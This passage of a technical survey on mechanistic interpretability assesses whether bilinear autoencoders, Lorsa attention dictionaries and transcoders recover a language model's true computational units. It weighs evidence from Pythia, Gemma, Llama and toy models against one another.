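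The exponential gap comes entirely from using the same τ for both atoms. With τ = 0.5, the quadratic atom is active when (w·x)² > 0.5, which means w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, while the flat atom is active when w·x is above 0.5. If the flat atom's threshold is √τ instead, the quadratic atom is active exactly twice as often as the flat one, because it responds to both signs. An SAE learns its own thresholds, so there is no reason to use the same τ for both.

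The thresholds in the example are also unrealistic. In 1,024 dimensions, w·x has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a threshold of 0.5 is 16 standard deviations from zero and neither atom would ever be active. The proof's normal approximation is inaccurate that far from zero, and the exact distribution gives a ratio nearer 10⁻⁹⁰. At a useful level of sparsity, the difference is very small. To be active on 0.1% of random activations, a flat atom needs a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations and a quadratic atom needs 3.3.

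### What the atoms have to do with the layer

Bilinear autoencoders fit activations, not a layer's map from input to output. Their atoms have the same algebraic form as the neurons of a bilinear layer, but training uses neither the layer's weights nor its output, so an atom need not correspond to a multiplication that the network performs. Individual atoms also change considerably with the training settings, even when the space they span stays nearly the same.

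Dooms and Gauderis ran two side experiments that bear on whether the resemblance to gated layers matters. In the first, they trained bilinear autoencoders on GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, whose feed-forward layers have no gates, and found reconstruction errors about 20% higher than on Qwen3, which uses SwiGLU. Gated layers could be producing more quadratic structure, but the older models are also weaker, and errors were generally lower on more capable models. In the second experiment, they added a nonlinearity to the encoder to make it more like a real gated layer, but reconstruction worsened and the overall loss rose.

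No intervention has yet tested the atoms. Dooms and Gauderis listed causal analysis as future work in 2025, and in 2026 Dooms and colleagues named causal ablation as the most fruitful next step. Dooms and Gauderis also write on the project's web page, *Bilinear Autoencoders*, that much work remains to verify the method. The usual test, replacing an activation with its reconstruction, is harder here than for a flat dictionary. The reconstruction X̂ is generally not an outer product, so it does not correspond to any single activation. Also, xxᵀ is the same for x and −x, although later layers treat them differently. An experimenter would first have to turn X̂ back into a vector, for instance by taking its leading eigenvector and choosing the sign that agrees with the original activation.

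## Do sparse one-dimensional heads recover the units of attention?

Bilinear autoencoders copy the algebra of a gated layer, but they aren't trained to predict the layer's output. Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), the main matched dictionary for attention layers, is trained to predict that output and also copies much of the layer's form. Its atoms are small attention heads that each write along a single direction, and they are about as easy to interpret as flat atoms. The published interventions test what these heads write, but not whether they select tokens to attend to in the same way the network does.

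### Where to look and what to copy

An attention head performs two operations, each with its own low-rank matrix. The first determines how much token t draws on an earlier token s, using a score computed from their activations:

score = xₜᵀ (WqᵀWₖ) xₛ / √d.

This is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each activation separately. The softmax then turns the scores for all available tokens into positive weights Aₜₛ that add up to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. The second operation uses the matrix WₒWᵥ to copy information from the tokens that receive weight. Researchers call WqᵀWₖ the query-key circuit and WₒWᵥ the output-value circuit. In Pythia-160M, both are 768×768 matrices with rank at most 64.

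Because of the rotation ambiguity, there are infinitely many ways to divide the product WₒWᵥ into one-dimensional parts, so a head's 64 dimensions are not natural units.

### Attention superposition

Some whole heads have a clear function. The best known are induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier, an induction head at a later "Harry" attends to "Potter" and makes it more likely to be the next token. But most heads are harder to explain. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that failed to interpret more than 90% of the heads in GPT-2. It also notes that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", complete acronyms and copy tokens as well.

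Their explanation is attention superposition, the hypothesis that one unit of behaviour can be spread over several heads while one head takes part in several units. Early evidence came from flat dictionaries. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes several heads in the same layer that together compute an atom active in questions starting with "Which". But an atom that combines several heads could also be a product of the dictionary's training.

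In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report a more direct test, which they describe as preliminary. They trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 atoms on an 18-layer model. Each atom moves information between tokens using a learned mixture of the layer's own attention patterns. When they restricted each atom to one head, the dictionary usually needed two to four times as many active atoms to reach the same error. The restricted atoms also attended more often between seemingly unrelated tokens. A single head is one possible mixture, so the unrestricted version should do at least as well if training succeeds, but the size of the difference supports the hypothesis.

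Units may also span layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors of two layers together, and it needed about half as many active atoms as two separate SAEs with the same error. A method that decomposes one layer at a time, such as Lorsa, would split such units.

### How Lorsa works

Lorsa replaces a layer's heads with thousands of smaller ones. At token t, it proceeds as follows.

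1. Each small head computes attention weights Aₜₛ from queries and keys, just as an ordinary head does.
2. It reduces every available activation to one number, vₛ = wᵥ·xₛ.
3. It adds these numbers up with the attention weights, which gives its coefficient z = Σₛ Aₜₛvₛ.
4. Lorsa keeps the K largest coefficients, as a TopK SAE does, and adds up zwₒ over those heads.

Training minimizes the squared distance between this sum and the original layer's output. The vectors wₒ play the same role as the atoms of a flat SAE, but Lorsa computes their coefficients differently. Since z is a sum over tokens, its terms show how much each token contributed to it.

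| | Pythia-160M | Its Lorsa | Llama-3.1-8B | Its Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Different query-key circuits | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Query and key dimensions | 64 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| Output dimensions per head | 64 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Heads active per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

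Lorsa keeps the layer's input, target and softmax, but unlike the original layer, it selects heads by the size of their coefficients. It also has eight times as many parameters, and only the output-value circuit of each head is one-dimensional. When He and colleagues reduced the query and key dimensions below those of the original heads at a fixed parameter budget, performance dropped sharply. They therefore kept the original dimensions and saved parameters by sharing each set of query and key weights among 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia and 128 in Llama.

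All heads in such a group have the same attention pattern. Without the selection step, the group's output would depend only on the sum of the matrices wₒwᵥᵀ, and the rotation ambiguity would fully return. So only sparsity can favor one set of heads over another within the group, just as in a flat dictionary. He and colleagues note that a group is almost identical to an ordinary head apart from the sparsity constraint.

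They also tested whether Lorsa needs to learn new attention patterns. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained when its query and key weights were initialized randomly, 11.2% when they started from the original weights and were trained further, and 12.4% when the original weights were frozen. The original patterns can reproduce the layer exactly if every dimension can be active, so the new patterns must help by making the output sparser, as one would expect under attention superposition. But the gain is only about one percentage point, and it comes from patterns that the network may never compute.

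Jermyn and colleagues had tried a more flexible design. Their replacement layer penalized high rank in the two circuits jointly instead of fixing the dimensions of its heads, so an induction unit could keep many dimensions in both. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the researchers could not solve the training problems and turned to simpler experiments.

### Comparison with flat dictionaries

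He and colleagues compared Lorsa with SAEs of the same size on the attention outputs of Pythia-160M. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each Lorsa head or SAE atom from its eight strongest examples, then used the explanation to predict activity on four other strong examples and four random ones. In a second version of the test, it predicted the contributions of earlier tokens. Across 24 layer-by-layer comparisons with 100 heads or atoms each, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six, significantly lower in three, and not significantly different in fifteen, which supports their conclusion that the two methods are on par.

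Lorsa had a higher reconstruction error than the SAE, but the comparison is uneven because an SAE receives the activation it has to reproduce. The two methods' errors also tended to occur on the same tokens and point in related directions. This may be because the attention output contains structure that no sparse sum of directions captures well. If so, one-dimensional heads would not solve the problem.

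Most atoms were inactive in both dictionaries. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) attribute this to attention outputs using only about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs, by a measure of how evenly the data spread over directions. Randomly initialized atoms therefore point partly in directions the layer barely uses. When Wang and colleagues initialized the atoms inside the space the data occupy and changed the optimizer, the share of inactive atoms in an SAE with a million atoms fell from 87% to below 1%. The method also helps Lorsa, but since it helps a flat dictionary so much, having many inactive atoms is not a reason to change the atoms' form.

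He and colleagues also argue that Lorsa is better for tracing circuits. A flat atom can receive contributions from many heads, each with its own attention pattern, whereas a Lorsa head has only one pattern to explain. This makes circuits simpler to trace, but they did not measure whether it makes them more accurate. In a two-layer model, they combined Lorsa with transcoders for the MLP layers and recovered the known induction circuit.

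### Induction, successor and arithmetic heads

Lorsa splits known heads into narrower ones. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues found separate induction heads for the word "you", last names, abbreviations and Italian text. They also found a successor head that attends to a number and promotes the next one, heads that suppress copying, and heads that attend to the first token. The conference version of the paper (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds induction heads that work on characters instead of whole tokens.

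About half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia come mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. The main text puts the share spread over several heads at about 25%, but the appendix figures add up to half. The Lorsa induction head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads.

In Llama-3.1-8B, several heads are active in arithmetic. For the prompt "36+62=", three heads carry information about the first number to the final token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way, responding to numbers that end in 2, numbers from 55 to 99, and numbers from 38 to 63. Some of these heads also respond to numbers in ordinary text, such as the football formation 4-4-2.

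The causal evidence for all these heads comes from path patching. He and colleagues removed a small head's output and let the change reach the prediction through the residual connections and MLP layers, but not through other attention heads. They used this to search for heads involved in a task. They plotted the resulting logit changes for the rediscovered heads, but tabulated effects only for Pythia's 144 original heads. On induction, the two largest effects in that table were 4.00 and 0.89, so a single original head already accounts for much of this behavior. They report no comparison with random Lorsa heads or with flat atoms.

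A more basic problem is that path patching subtracts zwₒ regardless of how z was computed. A flat atom with the same direction and coefficient would produce the same result, so the test cannot show that the small head's attention pattern is faithful. He and colleagues also removed SAE features from the queries or keys of Lorsa heads and measured the KL divergence between the old and new attention patterns. This shows which features the Lorsa heads' attention depends on, but the original network's attention may depend on other features.

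They did not compare heads across random seeds. Errors were nearly equal with random and original starting weights (11.3% and 11.2%), but this doesn't show that the runs found the same heads, since different sets of heads can reconstruct a layer equally well.

The true units also may not be one-dimensional. If some behaviours need one output dimension and induction needs many, atoms that share an attention pattern should form many small groups and a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their atoms by the heads they used and found a smooth range of group sizes, without a clear division between small and large. The narrow induction heads in Lorsa could therefore be separate units or parts of a larger one, and neither reconstruction nor interpretability scores can show which.

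### Attention scores as sums of feature pairs

The main alternative keeps the model's own heads and explains their scores. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use flat SAEs to write the activation at the query token as Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and the one at the key token as Σⱼ bⱼgⱼ, each with a bias and a reconstruction error. Because the score is bilinear, it becomes a sum over pairs:

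score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀWqᵀWₖgⱼ) / √d + terms with biases and errors.

The sum is exact, and each term is the amount that a pair of features, one at the query token and one at the key token, adds to or subtracts from the score. With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 pairs, so the method depends on a few of them accounting for most of the score.

Kamath and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which predicts "Sally" after "Aunt" if the text has already mentioned Aunt Sally. The relevant heads combined a general search for names with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. They then removed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names from the "Sally" token, but only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to change 3–10% of all heads, partly because later heads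 compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they do not. The researchers weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red on the query side of these heads. The first set of heads then attended less to "banana", the second set attended more, and the answer changed from yes to no. These experiments test why a head attends to a token, which path patching on Lorsa does not. However, each covers a single prompt, without success rates over a larger sample or controls with random features.

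The method explains attention scores but not the competition between tokens in the softmax, so an analyst has to work out by hand why a head gave little attention to the other tokens. It also inherits the SAE's errors and any instability in the SAE's features. If the network spreads a behaviour over several heads, the method leaves it spread over them, which is the problem Lorsa addresses. Lorsa shows what a small head moves and from which token, but the head's score still comes from a product of two 64- or 128-dimensional vectors, and that product needs explaining.

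Lorsa also jointly learns where to look and what to copy. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that the features important for a head's output need not be the ones that determine its attention. Jermyn and colleagues found that ordinary SAE features moved through single heads did no better than jointly learned ones, except when very few were active, and were harder to interpret. They take this as evidence that where a head looks and what it copies are coupled, which favours learning them together.

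Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a tool for Qwen3-1.7B that combines the two approaches. It uses Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLP layers, and lists the feature pairs that contribute most to each Lorsa head's score. These pairs explain the attention pattern Lorsa has learned, so they explain the network only if that pattern is faithful to it.

### What the query-key circuit is made of

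If attention had one-dimensional units throughout, rank-one pieces should also explain the attention scores. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with pairs of learned atoms, in which each query atom could interact with only one key atom. They struggled to reproduce the attention patterns with a reasonable number of active pairs, and about a thousand induction pairs accounted for nearly all of what they did reproduce.

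One reason may be that a single condition for attending can have several dimensions. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) measure this without a dictionary. They average the outer product qkᵀ over query-key pairs that match in some property, such as category, and subtract the average over pairs that do not match. If everything else is equal, the difference isolates the property. The rank of this difference gives the number of dimensions, and its singular vectors give the subspaces that carry the property in queries and keys. In artificial tasks with known properties, they found the correct ranks as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties separate.

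In Llama-3.1-8B, categories such as fruits and animals each had rank one. When the model had to recall which box contained an object, the object's position in the list had rank two or three and its identity had rank nine or ten. Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant part of the keys between the correct box and another one. Swapping both properties moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. This swap is a stronger causal test than any on Lorsa's attention patterns, but a researcher has to name the property in advance. The method also doesn't determine a unique set of directions within the subspace it identifies.

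Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, nevertheless use rank-one pieces successfully by decomposing the weights. They split the query and key matrices of a small four-layer model into outer products that can span all the heads in a layer. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, and one query piece can interact with several key pieces.

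One pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens. Removing its query piece strongly reduced this attention in every head that showed it, while removing any other query piece made no visible difference. The comparison is somewhat uneven because this piece is active on almost every token and most others are not. The result is still good causal evidence that one attention pattern is spread over several heads.

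For the output-value circuits, however, Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the heads sharing this pattern read mostly different information from the tokens they attend to. If so, the network uses one rule to select tokens and copies information from them along many directions. Lorsa heads that share query and key weights work the same way, so this sharing, which He and colleagues introduced to save parameters, may match the network better than fully independent one-dimensional heads would.

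## Does imitating a layer's computation recover its parts better than reconstructing its output?

Lorsa learns to predict an attention layer's output from the layer's input. A transcoder does the same for an MLP. Because its atoms are usually plain vectors, it shows the effect of the training target alone. In a small language model with known units, transcoders recover those units much better than SAEs do. The evidence is less clear in ordinary language models, where the atoms that agree best with a layer's computation are mostly near-copies of its neurons. A transcoder can also reproduce a layer's output by a mechanism the layer does not use.

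### How a transcoder differs from an SAE

A transcoder atom has an encoder vector e, an offset b and a decoder vector d. It adds d·ReLU(e·x + b) to the output, where x is the layer's input and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. An SAE for the same output has to find its atoms from the output itself, so its encoder detects patterns in that output, while a transcoder's encoder detects the input patterns that produce it.

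Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted to trace computations across layers. If there is an SAE on each side of an MLP, the effect of one atom on another passes through many neurons and changes with the input. Between transcoders, the direct contribution of atom i in one layer to atom j in a later layer is

zᵢ (dᵢ·eⱼ).

The coefficient zᵢ depends on the input, but dᵢ·eⱼ depends only on the weights. In one test, the researchers traced an atom's connections in GPT-2 small without looking at any text that activated it. The connections led back to atoms for semicolons, surnames, years and opening parentheses, so they guessed that the atom responded to semicolons between citations. The texts that most strongly activated it confirmed the guess.

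However, these weights belong to the transcoder, so they describe the network only if the transcoder works the way the layer does. The early comparisons with SAEs did not test this. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random atoms from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE without knowing which were which, and could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found a larger difference with automated scoring. A language model read an explanation of an atom and judged whether a text would activate that atom. For Pythia-160M, its judgments were right 79% of the time for transcoders and 70% for SAEs. But inserting the plain transcoder into the network raised the loss slightly more than inserting the SAE (1.23% against 1.10%). Adding a skip connection, a linear map from input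 to output alongside the atoms, reduced the transcoder's increase to 0.73%. The SAE had no such map, and the atoms don't describe what the map does, so the improvement is weak evidence about the training target.

### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a language model whose MLP layers are sparse by design. The model has five layers and 256-dimensional activations, and it learned from simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active ones contribute at each token:

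MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x)).

Row i of V_in is neuron i's key, which determines when the neuron is active, and column i of V_out is its value, the vector it writes. The output is therefore exactly a sum of at most eight known vectors. The neurons are fairly easy to interpret. A language model given only a description of a neuron was 87% accurate at identifying the texts that activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

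The researchers then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 atoms, eight of them active at a time. For each true value vector, they found the most similar decoder vector, then averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. They repeated the test with other sparsity rules, using three random seeds each.

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder, cosine with true values | SAE, cosine with true values | Transcoder, normalized error | SAE, normalized error |
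|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.068 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.025 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active on average | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.045 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.053 |

BatchTopK picks the largest coefficients across a batch of tokens, so the number of active atoms varies from token to token. Matryoshka training also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. In every row but the first, the transcoder selects its active units by a different rule from the layer's, yet it kept a clear lead. The training target therefore helps even when the functional form does not match exactly. The test doesn't show how much a larger mismatch would matter, because every transcoder atom still thresholds one linear projection and writes one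 vector, as the true neurons do.

The SAE did badly even though it could have used the true value vectors as its decoder. If any 16 value vectors are linearly independent, the uniqueness theorem for sparse codes implies that, with enough data, only the true dictionary can reproduce the outputs exactly with eight atoms at a time. The SAE's error was not zero, so it had not found this solution.

One likely obstacle for a dictionary that reconstructs the layer's output is that its encoder has to infer the eight active neurons from the sum of their value vectors. Suppose the value vectors were random directions and eight were active at strength 1. Projecting the sum onto each of the other 8,184 directions would give false readings with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the largest would be about 0.7. A simple encoder that relied on these projections would therefore tend to miss active neurons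 with strengths well below 0.7. The transcoder avoids this problem because it receives the layer's input, from which the true keys identify the active neurons exactly.

Even the transcoder was far from fully recovering the neurons. Its cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and the cosine between its encoder vectors and the true keys was 0.564, or 56 degrees. By chance, the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. The transcoder had the right number of atoms, the right sparsity, the right form and an error of about 1%, but its typical atom was still a poor copy of a neuron.

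### Matching atoms to gated neurons

Nobody knows the true units of an ordinary language model, but researchers can compare a transcoder's atoms with the layer's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) did this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* for 13 openly available transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two projections, so the researchers first had to find a single input direction to compare with an atom's encoder vector.

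Write the neuron's activation as σ(v·x)(w·x) and its output direction as p. When the activation is large, v·x is usually positive and σ hardly changes it, so the neuron computes approximately (v·x)(w·x). The direction in which this product grows fastest is its gradient,

(w·x)v + (v·x)w.

If the two projections are equal, the gradient points along v + w. If w·x is instead negative with the same magnitude, the activation is negative and its magnitude grows along v − w. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore split each neuron by sign into two units, one that detects v + w and writes p, and one that detects v − w and writes −p.

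A single direction is only an approximation. For example, suppose the vectors v and w are perpendicular and equally long. If v·x is 5 and w·x is 1, the gradient has a cosine similarity of only 0.83 with v + w.

Shabalin and Piotrowski call an atom a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7, with the same sign-split neuron. In the later half of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 7% of one dictionary but 53% of all activations. Across the 13 transcoders, their share of activations in the later layers ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven. In the layer of Gemma 3 4B that the researchers studied most, a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so it was not an exact copy.

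### Jacobian alignment

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians to find out which atoms reflect the layer's computation. A layer's Jacobian at a given token is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, which describes how the output would respond to any small change in the input. Each neuron contributes the outer product of its output direction and its gradient. A transcoder's Jacobian is also a sum of outer products, one deᵀ for each active atom. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's, with each matrix treated as a long list of numbers.

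In Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the transcoder and the layer was about 0.3. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all other atoms together reached only 0.05. These other atoms help reproduce the layer's output but hardly reflect how the layer responds to small changes.

An alignment of 0.3 is low even for the whole transcoder, partly because a sum of 64 outer products has rank at most 64, while the layer's Jacobian can have a much higher rank. Dictionaries whose atoms are whole linear maps, such as mixture of decoders, avoid this limit. But rank does not fully explain the low alignment. In late layers of the Gemma models, keeping only as many of the layer's most active neurons as the transcoder has active atoms gave an alignment 0.1 to 0.2 higher.

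The measure also favours neurons to some extent, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. An atom that combined many neurons could still score well if they acted together, but an atom for a rare pattern that barely affects the Jacobian would get little credit. Derivatives describe only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that they did not test faithfulness under larger interventions.

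### Agreement between training runs

SAEs trained from different random seeds learn mostly different atoms, and so did the transcoders in this study. The atoms that recurred were mostly neuron features, at least in TopK transcoders. With 32,000 atoms, 9,800 had a match in a second run with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, and 78% of these were neuron features. With a million atoms, neuron features made up 48% of the recurring atoms but still accounted for 77% of the recurring atoms' activations.

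The pattern did not hold for JumpReLU transcoders, where each atom activates only above a learned threshold. One with 262,000 atoms had about 67,000 recurring atoms but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring atoms did not match any individual neuron. Most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU, so this is a serious exception to the paper's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the recurring atoms that are not neuron features.

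They also trained two TopK SAEs on the output of a Gemma 3 4B layer, and both found neurons. At a threshold of 0.5, neuron features made up 4.4% of the atoms and 19% of activations. In a transcoder of the same size, they made up 5.4% and 20% at a stricter threshold of 0.7. Of the SAE's neuron features, 83% recurred in the second run, compared with 1.2% of its other atoms. Reconstructing the output can therefore recover many of a real layer's output directions, although the SAE's encoder does not show which inputs cause the layer to write them.

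Using the same architecture as the layer does not guarantee full recovery either. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a gated MLP to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B, with the same architecture and the same number of neurons (10,240). It left only 2.3% of the variance unexplained but recovered 73% of the original neurons at the 0.7 threshold. An MLP with half as many neurons recovered 28%, and one with a quarter as many recovered 6%.

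### Pruned neurons as a replacement

If the most faithful atoms are nearly neurons, one could use the neurons directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active sign-split neurons at each token and set the others to zero. This pruning alone badly disturbed Gemma 3 4B's predictions. They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. Measured by KL divergence, the corrected neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. The same pattern appeared across several models.

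The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because the linear map's training directly penalized KL divergence, which ordinary transcoder training does not do. A fair test would give the transcoder the same correction. On a separate measure of how completely a traced circuit accounts for a prediction, JumpReLU transcoders for Gemma did better than pruned neurons at practical levels of sparsity, but TopK transcoders did not.

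On 113 classification tasks covering broad concepts such as sentiment and programming language, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single atom in all eight models. Neurons did much worse on word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers picked the unit in the first six layers that best detected the pair, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, the text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases when the unit was a transcoder atom, and in none when it was a neuron.

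This advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, a Matryoshka transcoder reached 21.7%, a plain TopK transcoder 2.6%, and neurons 0.6%. Eight neurons together could detect the pairs almost perfectly, so the network need not use a separate unit for each pair. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents these features.

Other atoms appear to combine a few neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 were active. One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". But one transcoder had atoms whose strongest examples contained only "red". The decoder of one such atom had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron.

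The Sparse Transformer gives another reason to expect units that are not neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. If real layers are compressed similarly, an atom that closely copies a neuron is faithful to the layer's weights but still mixes several features.

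Interventions on arithmetic show that atoms that match neurons less well can still contribute to a computation. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder atoms that write to the same output subspace, and removing all of them lowered accuracy to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 that closely matched neurons left it at 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Removing the 24 along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 percentage points, so they do contribute once the others are gone, although Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artifacts of incomplete training.

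### Starting from the neurons

In TopK transcoders, atoms that do not match neurons often stay close to their random starting values. The median cosine between their encoder vectors before and after training was 0.48, while for atoms that match neurons it was close to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore initialized each encoder vector to the direction of a random sign-split neuron, with a little noise, and each decoder vector to zero. In a transcoder with 256,000 atoms, this raised the share of encoder vectors with a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron from 11% to 92%, and the share of decoder vectors from 12% to 93%.

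They describe this as structure that ordinary training cannot find, but a simpler explanation is that the atoms stayed where they started. The decoder vectors are better evidence, since they started at zero and had to learn their directions. But when an encoder is active together with a neuron, its decoder vector will learn to write something similar to what the neuron writes, so the decoder vectors' alignment may also follow from the initialization.

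A better test is whether the transcoder as a whole becomes more faithful. The researchers compared the usual random initialization with neuron initialization and two stronger interventions. One penalized atoms that were not combinations of four neurons, and the other let an atom activate only when its assigned neuron was among the most active.

| Transcoder (32 active atoms) | Variance unexplained | KL divergence | Jacobian alignment |
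|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 19.5% | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Neuron initialization | 20.9% | 1.16 | 0.238 |
| Penalty towards combinations of four neurons | 21.3% | 1.38 | 0.232 |
| Atoms tied to assigned neurons | 22.1% | 1.15 | 0.230 |

Neuron initialization lowered the KL divergence by 10% but barely changed the Jacobian alignment. At a threshold of 0.6, the penalty turned 67% of all atoms into neuron features, yet it raised the alignment by only 0.007. If resembling a neuron were enough to make an atom faithful, the gain should have been much larger. These interventions therefore seem to impose most of the resemblance, and the neurons that matter most for the Jacobian probably already had matching atoms.

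### The same output by a different mechanism

A transcoder could match a layer's output on all its training data and still compute it differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, calls this mechanistic unfaithfulness and constructs a small example, which he presents as very preliminary. The layer to imitate takes the absolute value of every entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

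yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

When the inputs are sparse random vectors, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned an additional atom of the form

p · ReLU(λp·x − b),

which detects this particular input and writes the correct answer for it. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for instance, it gives exactly p when x is p, and nothing when x is (1, 1, 0, 0, …). The original layer has no special unit for p. The transcoder learned one because of the sparsity penalty, since the faithful solution needs three active atoms for this input and the memorized one needs only a single atom.

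The output at p is the same either way, but the Jacobians differ. For the first three entries, they are

```
layer        memorizing atom
1 0 0        1 1 1
0 1 0        1 1 1
0 0 1        1 1 1
```

Each output of the real layer depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder, raising the first input would also raise the second and third outputs. An explanation based on this atom would therefore predict the wrong effect for an intervention, even though the reconstruction error at p is zero.

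Olah argues that transcoders are riskier than SAEs because a transcoder replaces the layer's computation and can therefore be wrong about how it works. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, so its atoms can be inconvenient for explaining the next computation without being wrong about the current one. The risk is somewhat limited for a single-layer transcoder because it has to produce the correct output after only one nonlinear step.

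### Skipping a step

Cross-layer transcoders remove this limit. Their atoms read from one layer but can write to that layer and every later one, which shortens traced circuits when several layers strengthen the same feature. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show that such a transcoder can skip steps the network takes.

They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which equals 1 only when a is true and b is false. The second layer has one neuron, which adds up their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it is active only if both XORs are true.

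With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer atoms. Four of its first-layer atoms each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. The other four detected cases in which one XOR was false. The transcoder had become a lookup table whose circuit has no connection between the layers, even though cutting that connection in the real network destroys the answer.

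The training objective favors this shortcut because an atom that is already active can write to more layers with little added penalty. Some versions also penalize the length of the decoder vectors, but they usually concatenate the vectors for all layers first. One atom that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers then has a length of 2, while four atoms that each write to one layer have a total length of 4. This may not be the whole explanation, since a commenter who penalized each layer's length separately in Qwen 3 saw little change in how active atoms were distributed over the layers.

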